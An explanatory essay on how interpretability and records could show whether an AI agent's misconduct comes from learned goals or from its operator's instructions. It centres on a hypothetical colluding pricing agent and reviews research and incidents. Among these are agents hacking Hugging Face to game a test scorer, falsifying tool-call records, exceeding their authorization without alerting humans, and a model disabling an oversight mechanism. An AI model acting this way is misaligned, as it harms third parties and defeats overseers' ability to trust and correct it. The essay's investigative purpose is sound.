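# Interpretability evidence for attributing organizational misconduct to an AI model's learned goals

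## The question and the technical background

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes internally. Researchers developed it to understand and debug models, but it may also help explain misconduct by an AI agent. When an agent inside a company breaks the law, investigators may want to know whether the cause was something the model learned in training or the way the company set the agent up. Both explanations can fit the same conduct and records, so evidence from inside the model might help distinguish them.

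In a hypothetical case, a large retailer has several AI agents price its household goods. It instructs them to "maximize margin" and scores them weekly on the margin they achieve. Rival chains run their own pricing agents. Over several months, the retailer's agents exchange messages with the rivals' agents and agree on minimum prices. No manager asked for this. Investigators have the messages, so they know that the agreement exists, but they don't know whether the model or the firm's orders caused it.

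The case has to be hypothetical because, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out, companies began using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. But it is plausible. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses experiments on "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without humans designing them to collude. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that an Anthropic model running a simulated business noted that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination.

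An agent like the retailer's involves two companies: the developer, which trained the model, and the operator, here the retailer, which deploys it and chooses its instructions, tools and metrics. If the words "maximize margin" and the weekly score led to the agreement, the retailer can fix the fault by changing both, and retraining the model may leave the cause in place. If the agreement came from a disposition the model learned in training, new metrics may only make the problem appear elsewhere. The developer then has to retrain the model, and every other operator using it has reason to worry. The cause also affects who may be held responsible for the harm, though that may be both companies, since a careless instruction and a badly trained model can both contribute.

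### How a language-model agent works

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). How it computes these probabilities depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that normally stay fixed while the agent is at work. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights, first to improve the network's predictions on enormous amounts of text and then to earn higher rewards on tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains that developers design the training process but not the capabilities that result, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. So neither the retailer nor the developer has a specification in which to look up what the model is disposed to pursue.

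The other input is the context: all the text available to the model when it computes the next token. It usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. A real one gives the flavour. For Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a model called Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, under a system prompt that included the sentence "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". The retailer's "maximize margin" would sit in the same place. Below it come the records: last week's sales, rivals' current prices, incoming messages, and the margin score if the retailer shows it to the agents. (A score that never reaches the context, and that nobody uses for further training, cannot influence the model at all, however much the managers care about it.)

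The network processes the context in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. When the agent processes a rival's price for detergent, the activations at those tokens might carry the information that the price is low, that it belongs to a competitor, and that a matching cut is one possible response. The network computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's activations. Software then selects a token and appends it to the context, and the computation runs again.

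Before acting, many agents write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. The pricing agent might write that a cut would start a price war and that a message to the rival could avoid one. To act, it writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognizes and carries out, for example by changing a price or sending the message. The software then adds the result to the context. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's shop agent in *Project Vend* had tools for searching the web, talking to customers and keeping notes. Notes matter to an investigator because a plan that the pricing agent writes down on Monday can re-enter its context on Tuesday. The plan may therefore survive for months without any counterpart in the weights.

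### Where a goal could sit

Suppose first that the context alone leads the model to propose a price floor. Training taught the model to follow instructions and predict how competitors react, but gave it no particular tendency to pursue profit. Its instruction is to maximize margin, and its records show that competitors matched every price cut. From these it infers that a price floor would help, and it proposes one. If the retailer changes the instruction to "stay close to the market average", the proposals stop.

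Suppose the developer trained the model on thousands of simulated businesses and rewarded it for profit in each. The weights might then encode a learned goal, roughly a disposition that persists when instructions and metrics change. An agent with such a goal might seek out rivals even if the retailer had told it to clear old stock as cheaply as possible.

A mixture seems at least as plausible. Training could leave a disposition to raise whatever number the context presents as the score, with little regard for the means, and the operator's metric would then supply the number. Without the metric, this agent would have no number to raise, while a differently trained model given the same metric might pursue margin without contacting anyone. It can also be unclear which company produced a goal in the weights. If the retailer trained the model further on its own margin scores, it changed the weights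 itself, so a goal in them would not automatically be the developer's doing.

*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) gives some sense of how the two sources combine. In its experiment, nine language models set prices for 300 rounds in simulated markets with two or three firms. Each agent's prompt described it as a pricing manager, and in each round it received its own last price, its competitors' last prices and its cumulative profit. The agents could not message each other, so any coordination had to be tacit. One version of the prompt stressed long-run cumulative profit, and the other added that a lower price may increase sales. Neither mentioned collusion. In the two-firm market, where a unit cost 1 to supply, independent competitors would settle at a price of about 1.47 and a perfect cartel at about 1.92. Some models kept prices above the competitive level, to different degrees.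 Since the models faced the same market and prompts, those differences presumably come largely from training. But the models could as easily differ in skill, for instance in predicting a rival's next move, as in what they are disposed to pursue.

Looking inside a model does not automatically show whether misconduct came from its learned goals or its context, because activations depend on both the weights and the context. An order to maximize margin will put something about margin into the activations of any model that can process the sentence. If investigators find a representation of high prices while the agent is negotiating with a rival, they still need to change the context and see what remains to learn where that representation came from.

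### What transcripts leave open

An investigation would normally start with the transcript, which records everything in the agent's context, along with the agent's reasoning and tool calls. It is easy to read and may contain a plain statement of why the agent acted as it did, but it is unclear how far investigators can rely on that statement.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what shaped its action. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. They asked the models for views on questions such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and planted hints about the user's own leanings. Each hint appeared either in the user's message or in tool output, such as an email chain, and either stated the preference or implied it. Among the answers that agreed with the hinted preference, the researchers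 counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. A passing mention of the preference did not count.

On every model, that decision appeared in the reasoning less often when the hint came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between hints in the user message and hints from a tool ranged from 8 percentage points on one model to 77 on another. Warning the model in the prompt that its reasoning would be monitored did not reliably close this gap. Some answers may have matched a hint by coincidence, although the researchers limited this by keeping only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the hint. The hints also concerned opinions, whereas a pricing agent works with numbers. Even so, the finding is awkward for the retailer's investigators, because agents typically receive information such as rivals'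 prices and margin scores through tools.

Written reasoning can also be misleading about what it does mention. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It said the models had apparently thought the targets were part of a simulation, since their reasoning regularly described them that way. In a later, fuller assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still trusts written reasoning and the model's answers to follow-up questions more than the other methods it used, saying that researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

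Even accurate reasoning can leave the question open. Lee and Park compared what their pricing agents wrote with statistical patterns in the prices they set. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intent accurately, but its account of which factors drove its prices fitted the data poorly. With three firms in the market, GPT-5's references to its rivals matched the measured dependence between the firms' prices perfectly, and it still priced above the competitive level. So a model can reason candidly and still collude. If the retailer's agent truthfully wrote "holding the floor protects our margin", that would not show whether it had a learned goal of profit or was only carrying out its instructions, because a model would write the same sentence in either case.

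### Tools for looking further

Researchers have several ways to look for evidence beyond the transcript. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. For the pricing case, they would collect activations from examples where an agent is coordinating with a competitor and examples where it isn't, train the probe to separate them, and apply it to the disputed episode. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A probe for collusion might respond to any mention of a competitor.

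A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is supposed to be present. Researchers look for directions because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. They still haven't agreed on exactly what counts as a feature.

An investigator using a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder relaxes this requirement. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The network learns these features during training, and people or other models label them afterwards by inspecting the text on which they are active. An investigator might therefore find a feature for price agreements without having searched for one, or might find that the dictionary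 has none.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses ordinary English in place of a sparse autoencoder's learned dictionary (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). In the design from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes NLAs as a common tool in audits of models before release. Their descriptions are easy to read, which is a hazard because they can contain false claims.

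Researchers can test whether a representation affects a model's behaviour by altering the activations while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations, and ablation removes one. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model was about to end a rhyming couplet with the word "rabbit". When they steered its activations towards "mouse", the ending changed to match roughly half the time. With the pricing agent, a researcher could remove a direction that seems to stand for price agreements and see whether the agent still offers its rivals a price floor.

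In resampling, researchers re-run the model from some point in a recorded transcript, often after editing it, and count how often the behaviour recurs. This needs no access to activations. Here they might start just before the first message to a rival, replace "maximize margin" with a neutral instruction, and run the agent a few hundred times. Anthropic notes that edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original situation, and that a model may misbehave in a re-run partly because it is continuing misconduct already in the record. The starting point therefore matters a good deal. If investigators restart the pricing agent after it has begun bargaining with a rival, it may continue towards a price floor under almost any instruction, whether or not it has a learned goal.

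## Stating the claim so that evidence could refute it

An investigator who reports that "the model's learned goal caused the price agreement" is making four claims at once, and any of them could fail. For the retailer's agents, they are:

1. Representation: while an agent negotiated with a rival, its activations represented some outcome, such as a high margin for the retailer.
2. Use: this representation helped select the agent's actions, including its offer of a price floor.
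3. Persistence: it would still do so if the retailer changed the instruction and the score.
4. Origin: the disposition came from training, and not from something in the context.

A successful probe is not enough to show that a model represents a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give three conditions for representation, drawn from earlier work by Harding. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at the relevant task. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If researchers copy activations from an input that has the property into an input that lacks it, the model should become more likely to mistake the second input for one that has it. For example, they could copy activations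 from a week in which a rival accepted a price floor into a week in which no rival had written, and see whether the agent behaves as if it had a deal.

This definition already counts use as part of representation, but the two are still worth separating because an investigator will often have a probe result long before any evidence of use. The representation must also be used in the conduct under investigation. The agent needs to represent margins to fill in its weekly report, but that representation might play no part in what it writes to competitors.

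A representation that affects the offer may still not be a goal. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) separates the content of a state from the attitude a system takes to it. An agent could take "all three chains charge the same for detergent" to be true, suppose it in order to work out the consequences, or try to bring it about. Any of these could change the price the agent sets, but only the last is a goal. A goal should also affect which means the agent chooses. If messages to rivals stopped raising prices and some other action began to, an agent with the goal would tend to switch to that action. An agent has a goal-like structure when its representations of an outcome help select actions towards that outcome across different situations, though this structure could still come entirely from the system prompt.

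Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing attitudes, which it would encode in its weights. A learned goal is a standing disposition, but a reading from the recorded negotiation captures only what was active at the time. It therefore cannot establish whether the goal persists or where it came from.

Offers that continue under a new instruction and a new score don't necessarily come from a learned goal either. The agent may still be following a plan in its notes, in which case the offers may stop once investigators clear the notes.

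### What else could explain the messages

At least five other explanations fit the retailer's records. The agent may have obeyed its instruction, pursued the score, played a role that the prompt suggested, misjudged its situation, or continued what it had already begun. The table gives the predictions that seem to follow from each explanation. These predictions come from reasoning, not experiments.

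| Explanation | Readings during the negotiation | What should happen when investigators change the context |
|---|---|---|
| Learned goal of profit | High margin is represented and guides the choice of actions | Both the representation and its influence survive a new instruction, a new score and cleared notes |
| Obedience to instructions | The order to maximize margin is represented and guides the choice | Under "stay close to the market average", the guiding content changes and the offers stop |
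| Pursuit of the given metric | The score, and the effect of each action on it, are represented | If the score counts units sold, the guiding content shifts from margin to units |
| Role adopted from the prompt | A character, such as a ruthless pricing manager, is represented | A neutral job description weakens the character and the offers, even with the same instruction and score |
| Mistaken belief about the situation | A false premise is represented, such as that the rivals are branches of the same retailer | Correcting the premise stops the offers |
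| Continuation of earlier actions | The previous exchange and its commitments have most of the influence | A restart before the first message, with cleared notes, removes the effect |

Since the order to maximize margin would put margin into the activations anyway, the predictions in the last column do most of the work.

Some of the alternatives are hard to separate in the original episode. The retailer's instruction and its score both refer to margin, so investigators would have to make them conflict, for instance by telling the agent to stay close to the market average while still showing it the margin score. The effect of a role is harder to isolate, because the prompt may select a character whose behavior the model learned in training. For example, Lee and Park's prompts called each agent a pricing manager, and a model's training text presumably includes pricing managers who fixed prices.

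A mistaken belief can't fully explain the messages, since a belief leads to action only in combination with something the agent is trying to do. If the agent mistook its rivals for sister branches, obedience would be enough to produce the messages, because branches of one company routinely coordinate prices. Continuation might account for the later months of the agreement, but it can't explain the first message.

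### A trained readiness with a supplied target

The table leaves out the combination of a trained disposition and a supplied metric, which may be the most realistic case. In its strongest form, the disposition is a readiness to finish any assigned task by any means. A model with this disposition might post fake reviews if its target were units sold instead of margin.

A simple persistence test would wrongly clear this model. When investigators replace the margin score, the offers to rivals stop, and they conclude that the metric caused the misconduct. But the model still pursues whatever target the context sets past the limits it should respect. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes the corresponding formal point that when an agent takes an instruction as part of its input, a measure of how far it pursues goals has to include the instruction among the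 things its goal can depend on. Investigators should therefore vary the target and look for broken limits of any kind, not only for price agreements.

There is some evidence that readiness of this sort differs between models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal it has been given. They score it as

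$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $R$ is an expected performance: the model's own, that of random actions, and the performance the model would reach if it made full use of its capabilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well.

The researchers tested eight models on small tasks with toy blocks to estimate how well each would do if it fully used its abilities, then on larger tasks that combined the small ones. In one larger task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower using noisy height measurements that it could repeat. Every model took fewer measurements per block in this task than when measuring was its only job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once.

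The models ranked in roughly the same order across all four main tasks, which suggests that the trait depends more on the model than on the task. The prompt mattered too. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it," though still well short of full use of its capabilities, and worse when told that its answer didn't matter.

This measures effort, not willingness to break rules, and the block tasks gave the agent no reason to break any. Everitt and colleagues do describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for using unethical means towards a longer-term goal. For the retailer's model, a more relevant test would add an explicit limit, such as "do not discuss prices with competitors", and count how often the agent breaks it under different targets. Investigators should also check whether the retailer instructed the model to be ruthless. If the retailer's prompt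 stated that nothing else mattered, the retailer supplied some of the readiness to break rules as well as the target.

Some invented numbers show why "model or metric" is a false choice here. Suppose that investigators run the retailer's model and a comparison model 100 times in each of two conditions, and count the runs in which the agent offers a rival a price floor:

| | Margin instruction and score | Neutral instruction, no score |
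|---|---|---|
| Retailer's model | 60 | 2 |
| Comparison model | 5 | 1 |

Changing the instruction and score would prevent 58 of the 60 offers, and changing the model would prevent 55. These add up to far more than 60 because most of the offers needed both causes, so it makes no sense to ask what share each cause contributed.

A finding should report the combined effect of the model and its instructions. It might read: "Under the retailer's margin instruction and score, this model offered rivals a price floor in 60 of 100 runs, and the comparison model did so in 5. Without the instruction and score, the counts fell to 2 and 1. This model also often broke explicit limits when given other targets. It showed little tendency to pursue margin when nobody had assigned that target." The retailer learns that a different instruction would have prevented most of the offers, and the developer learns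 that its model is unsafe with ambitious targets in general. Whether either fact amounts to intent is a separate legal question.

The finding also has to include its comparisons and the reasons for choosing them. The retailer's model will look like the main cause if it is compared with a very cautious model, but the metric will look like the main cause if the other model colludes just as readily.

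### When it is warranted to attribute a goal

All of this assumes that investigators can tell when a model has a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. Existing accounts fall roughly into those based on predictions and those based on the system's internals.

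On the predictive view, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and use it to measure goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, and cheese appears at random on the left or the right. They model a cheese-seeking mouse that is as random as possible for its level of success, choose the level that best fits the real mouse, and calculate how much better this model predicts the real mouse's moves than a coin toss would. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the model gives its moves an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for the coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

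Several results from this work carry over to the pricing case:

- The score depends on which outcomes researchers consider. Any agent that acts predictably looks perfectly directed at producing its own actions, so it would tell them little to measure whether a language model is directed at the text it writes. If they never think of the real target, on the other hand, the score can be misleadingly low.
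- Easy targets provide weak evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the score for reaching it fell, because more strategies now reached it anyway. Likewise, a high margin in a month when every retailer's margin rose would say little about the agent.
- A means can look like an end. If the agent's actions affect margin only through shelf prices, it will appear at least as directed at those prices as at margin. To separate the two, investigators could simulate a market in which high prices reduce margin.

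MacDermott and colleagues also point out that computing their measure requires running different strategies in the environment, so observational data such as the retailer's logs wouldn't be enough. Two goals that predict the logged behaviour equally well may also lead to different behaviour in new conditions. They suggest that work on a network's internals could eventually help with this problem and with finding the right outcomes to measure, but they considered such work immature in 2024.

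Goldstein and Lederman (2025) describe a stronger version of the predictive view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, activations are useful clues to a model's goals, but a model could have a goal without any internal state that resembles one.

Other philosophers put more weight on a system's internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy doesn't transfer to goals, because a goal concerns something that may not have happened yet, so an investigator can't validate a supposed goal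 by checking it against the facts. The use criterion does apply to goals and is one of the four claims above.

The two approaches call for much the same experiments and differ mainly when the evidence is incomplete. If the claim "this model pursues its assigned target past explicit limits" predicts behaviour well across many situations, but nobody can find a matching representation, investigators should report a stable disposition with an unknown mechanism, which the developer could still act on.

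*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) directly tests the predictive view for beliefs. Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts about each case, some asking how likely something was and others asking for a decision or offering a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief in each case, then used that number to predict the other answers.

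This worked well for highly capable models, whose predicted answers fell in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked much less well for weaker models. For the best models, just asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance. This makes the mistaken-belief explanation more testable, since investigators could ask the pricing agent in several ways whether the companies it is writing to are competitors, and check whether its answers are consistent and predict what it does.

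However, they would need to ask at the right point. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers. A belief that guided the recorded negotiation might therefore be absent from a fresh run with the same prompt. The test also concerns beliefs, not goals, and covers only yes-or-no questions and one-off decisions. An equivalent test for goals would have to show that one inferred outcome predicts an agent's choices under many different instructions.

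### Two sceptical objections

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have been too quick to see intentions in AI behaviour. They compare research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, systematically and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realizing it. In Nim's longest "sentence", he used 16 signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. The early researchers had relied on anecdotes and had never said what a more mundane explanation would predict.

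Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research. In one prominent experiment, a model prompted to achieve its goal "at all costs" sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This shows what the model can do under such an instruction, but it is weak evidence of what the model tends to do without one. Similarly, if an investigator finds "holding the floor protects our margin" in the pricing agent's reasoning, that line is something like "water bird", a suggestive phrase with more than one possible explanation.

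This is a good reason to reject many claims about learned goals, but it doesn't show that such claims are untestable. Summerfield and colleagues say they don't mean to dismiss scheming, and they ask for control conditions and clearer theories. The rival explanations in the table can serve as the boring hypotheses they found missing. Looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem by itself. A researcher who searches a large dictionary of features, finds one labeled "price agreement" and quotes the places where it is active still has only anecdotal evidence.

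*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) raises the separate concern that human concepts may not fit what a model represents. A network with $N$ possible internal states has $2^N$ ways of dividing them into two groups, far more than people could describe compactly. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these divisions play no role in the model's processing. Whether trained models rely on any that humans have no concept for is an open empirical question, but current methods would tend to miss them. Probes need labels, so researchers mostly find concepts they already had. For example, the structure behind the price offers might match "profit" in retail but diverge from it elsewhere, and the label would then lead to wrong predictions about the model's next job.

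Part of the answer comes from the same paper, which separates identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can locate a direction in activation space, remove it and measure the effect without knowing what it means. So they could test use, persistence and origin even for a direction they can identify only by its coordinates. They might find, for example, that removing it sharply reduces the offers under every instruction they try. That could be enough for the developer to start work on a fix, but it wouldn't justify saying that the model was pursuing profit, because the investigators would have no evidence that the direction represents that outcome.

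## Getting the model, the records and the access

Most of the tests that could separate a learned goal from an instruction require running the model again. The retailer's investigators should therefore preserve the following as soon as they learn of the price agreement:

- The exact model version. A product name isn't enough, because a developer can update the model behind it. Investigators need an identifier for the weights and a commitment from the developer to keep them after it retires the model.
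- The system prompts, with the date of every change. If "maximize margin" replaced a milder instruction a week before the first message to a rival, the timing is evidence against the instruction.
- The metrics and their changes, including what the agents saw of them. A score that first appeared in the context in March can't explain an offer made in February.
- Tool outputs, exactly as the agents received them. Nobody can query last spring's market again.
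- Full transcripts, including written reasoning, notes and messages from other agents.
- Sampling settings, which govern how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Some settings make it pick the likeliest token nearly every time, while others let in more variety, so an agent that offers a price floor in 60 of 100 runs under one setting might do so in 40 under another.
- An earlier checkpoint, meaning a copy of the weights saved at an earlier point in training. If the copy from before the training on simulated businesses rarely offers a price floor under the same prompt, suspicion falls on that training.
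- Relevant training data, including the tasks for which the developer rewarded the model and records of its attempts. These could show whether it earned rewards for coordinating with competitors.

Saving too many records is safer than saving too few. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by its models, but missed a set that should have been included. It noticed the missing set only in August, while gathering records for outside investigators, and found in it a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

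A complete log of messages may not show the text the model was given at each step. When a context grows too long, the software may compact it, replacing earlier material with a summary. Anthropic found that, during one of its incidents, the model almost never acknowledged possible real-world harm when questioned late in the transcript, but did so about 40% of the time just after a compaction. Investigators therefore need the context from each step, including the summaries.

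### What can be recomputed

Since activations depend only on the weights and the context, the activation at layer $l$ for the token at position $t$ is

$$a_{l,t} = f_l(\theta;\, x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens in the context so far. Anyone who has both can feed the recorded text through the network and recover the activations behind the first message to a rival, apart from small numerical differences between computers. The sampling settings don't matter for this, since the transcript already contains the tokens that the software picked.

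This means nobody has to save activations while the agent works, which would take a lot of storage. In a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, stored at two bytes each, one token produces about 1.3 megabytes. A transcript of a million tokens would need about 1.3 terabytes.

However, the text has to be complete. If the log leaves out the chain of thought, the recomputed activations will be those of a model that wrote to its rival without first reasoning about a price war. They may be wrong even if they look sensible.

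Resampling is less exact because, if the agent words its offer differently in a re-run, there is no record of how the rival would have replied. Anthropic had another Claude model simulate the missing tool outputs in its longer re-runs, so the results depend partly on how accurate those simulations were.

If the weights are gone, investigators can still read the agent's reasoning and establish the order of events, but they can't recompute activations, ask the model questions or test it under a new instruction. A newer version is a poor substitute because it may behave differently. In Anthropic's simulated replication of one incident, the model involved would take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

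If the transcripts are gone but the weights survive, investigators can build similar situations and test how the model tends to behave. These tests may reveal a standing disposition, but they can't show what was active in the model during the negotiation or whether the disposition had any part in it.

### Who can make which reading

The retailer probably uses the model as a remote service, sending text to the developer's computers and receiving text back. It has the best records of its own prompts and metrics but no access to activations. Its transcripts may also be incomplete, since developers often give customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. The developer holds the weights but may not know about the retailer's weekly score, and it may not have kept the retailer's data.

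| Reading | Retailer using a remote service | Developer | What an outside investigator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's reasoning | Often only a summary | Yes, if it kept the transcripts | Unedited transcripts |
| Ask follow-up questions or resample | Yes, with limits, while that version is in service | Yes | Permission to query the same version |
| Read activations with probes, sparse autoencoders or NLAs | No | Yes | The weights, or developer staff who run the tools |
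| Steer or ablate | No | Yes | The same, with permission to alter activations during a run |
| Compare with an earlier checkpoint | No | Yes, if it kept one | The checkpoint |
| Search the training data | No | Yes | The data, or a way to run searches over it |

A retailer that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could read and alter the model's activations itself. But it would usually lack the training data and earlier checkpoints, so it would have the most difficulty establishing where a disposition came from.

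Both companies have an interest in the answer, which is the main reason to bring in an outsider. An outsider who can't take the weights away might write the tests and have the developer run them. The outsider would then have to trust that the developer used the right model and returned every result. Recomputing the probabilities of tokens in the disputed transcript would partially check that the model was the right one, because a different model would usually assign different probabilities.

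### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could learn about the break-in mainly from transcripts. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models in their analysis.

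About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident, and the investigators couldn't query it. So even if the weights were intact, the investigators couldn't use them to ask follow-up questions, repeat runs or read activations.

For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI added transcripts from a simpler search, bringing the total to about 1,300.

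To check how complete their records were, the investigators drew 100 random messages between the agents and tried to trace each to its author. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, and concluded that their records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The retailer's investigators could likewise take a random sample of the messages that rivals received and check how many appear in the preserved transcripts.

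In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had tampered with the record of a tool call to show a false command or result. Every case METR found was an obvious small-scale test. METR looked for subtler tampering and found none, but couldn't rule it out. The agents' stated purpose was to deceive the test's automated scorer, not people.

This kind of tampering would do limited damage to a reading of activations because, according to METR, the technique did not let agents see any output that was missing from the transcript. The transcript would therefore still contain the text the model received, even where it misstated what had happened on the computer. Tampering is still a reason to keep the retailer's logs where the pricing agent can't write to them. METR argued in an October 2026 post that the tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure, since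 the systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### What METR concluded about motive

OpenAI initially reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to trick the scorer.

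The numbers behind this are only suggestive. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled their apparent reasons. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or attempts for roughly 30%. METR had no time to inspect these labels carefully, and it thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. However, METR's interpretation is supported by the fact that many agents were already confident that their task had no solution, and that the attack grew out of a larger joint effort to fool the scorer.

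There is better evidence that the agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for agents deciding that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test, and saw none. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

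After reading a paper about the test, the agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

In the terms of the pricing case, this looks like pursuit of a given metric past known limits, made worse by a false belief. It doesn't show whether training had produced a tendency to behave this way. Many agents also put their own tasks at risk to help others. They may have learned to cooperate in training, or they may have taken the requests they received from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, but following this up was outside the investigation's scope.

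METR calls its answers preliminary, with good reason. The investigators couldn't read most of the material themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. They couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR states that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

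### Proposals for deeper access

METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (July 28) describes what a fuller investigation would need. As The Decoder summarizes the proposal, independent researchers should lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff, and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar episodes. Developers could help further by retraining models without particular parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts.

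The Hugging Face investigation answered questions similar to several in the proposal. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These omissions are serious for attribution because they concern the origin and persistence of whatever drove the agents.

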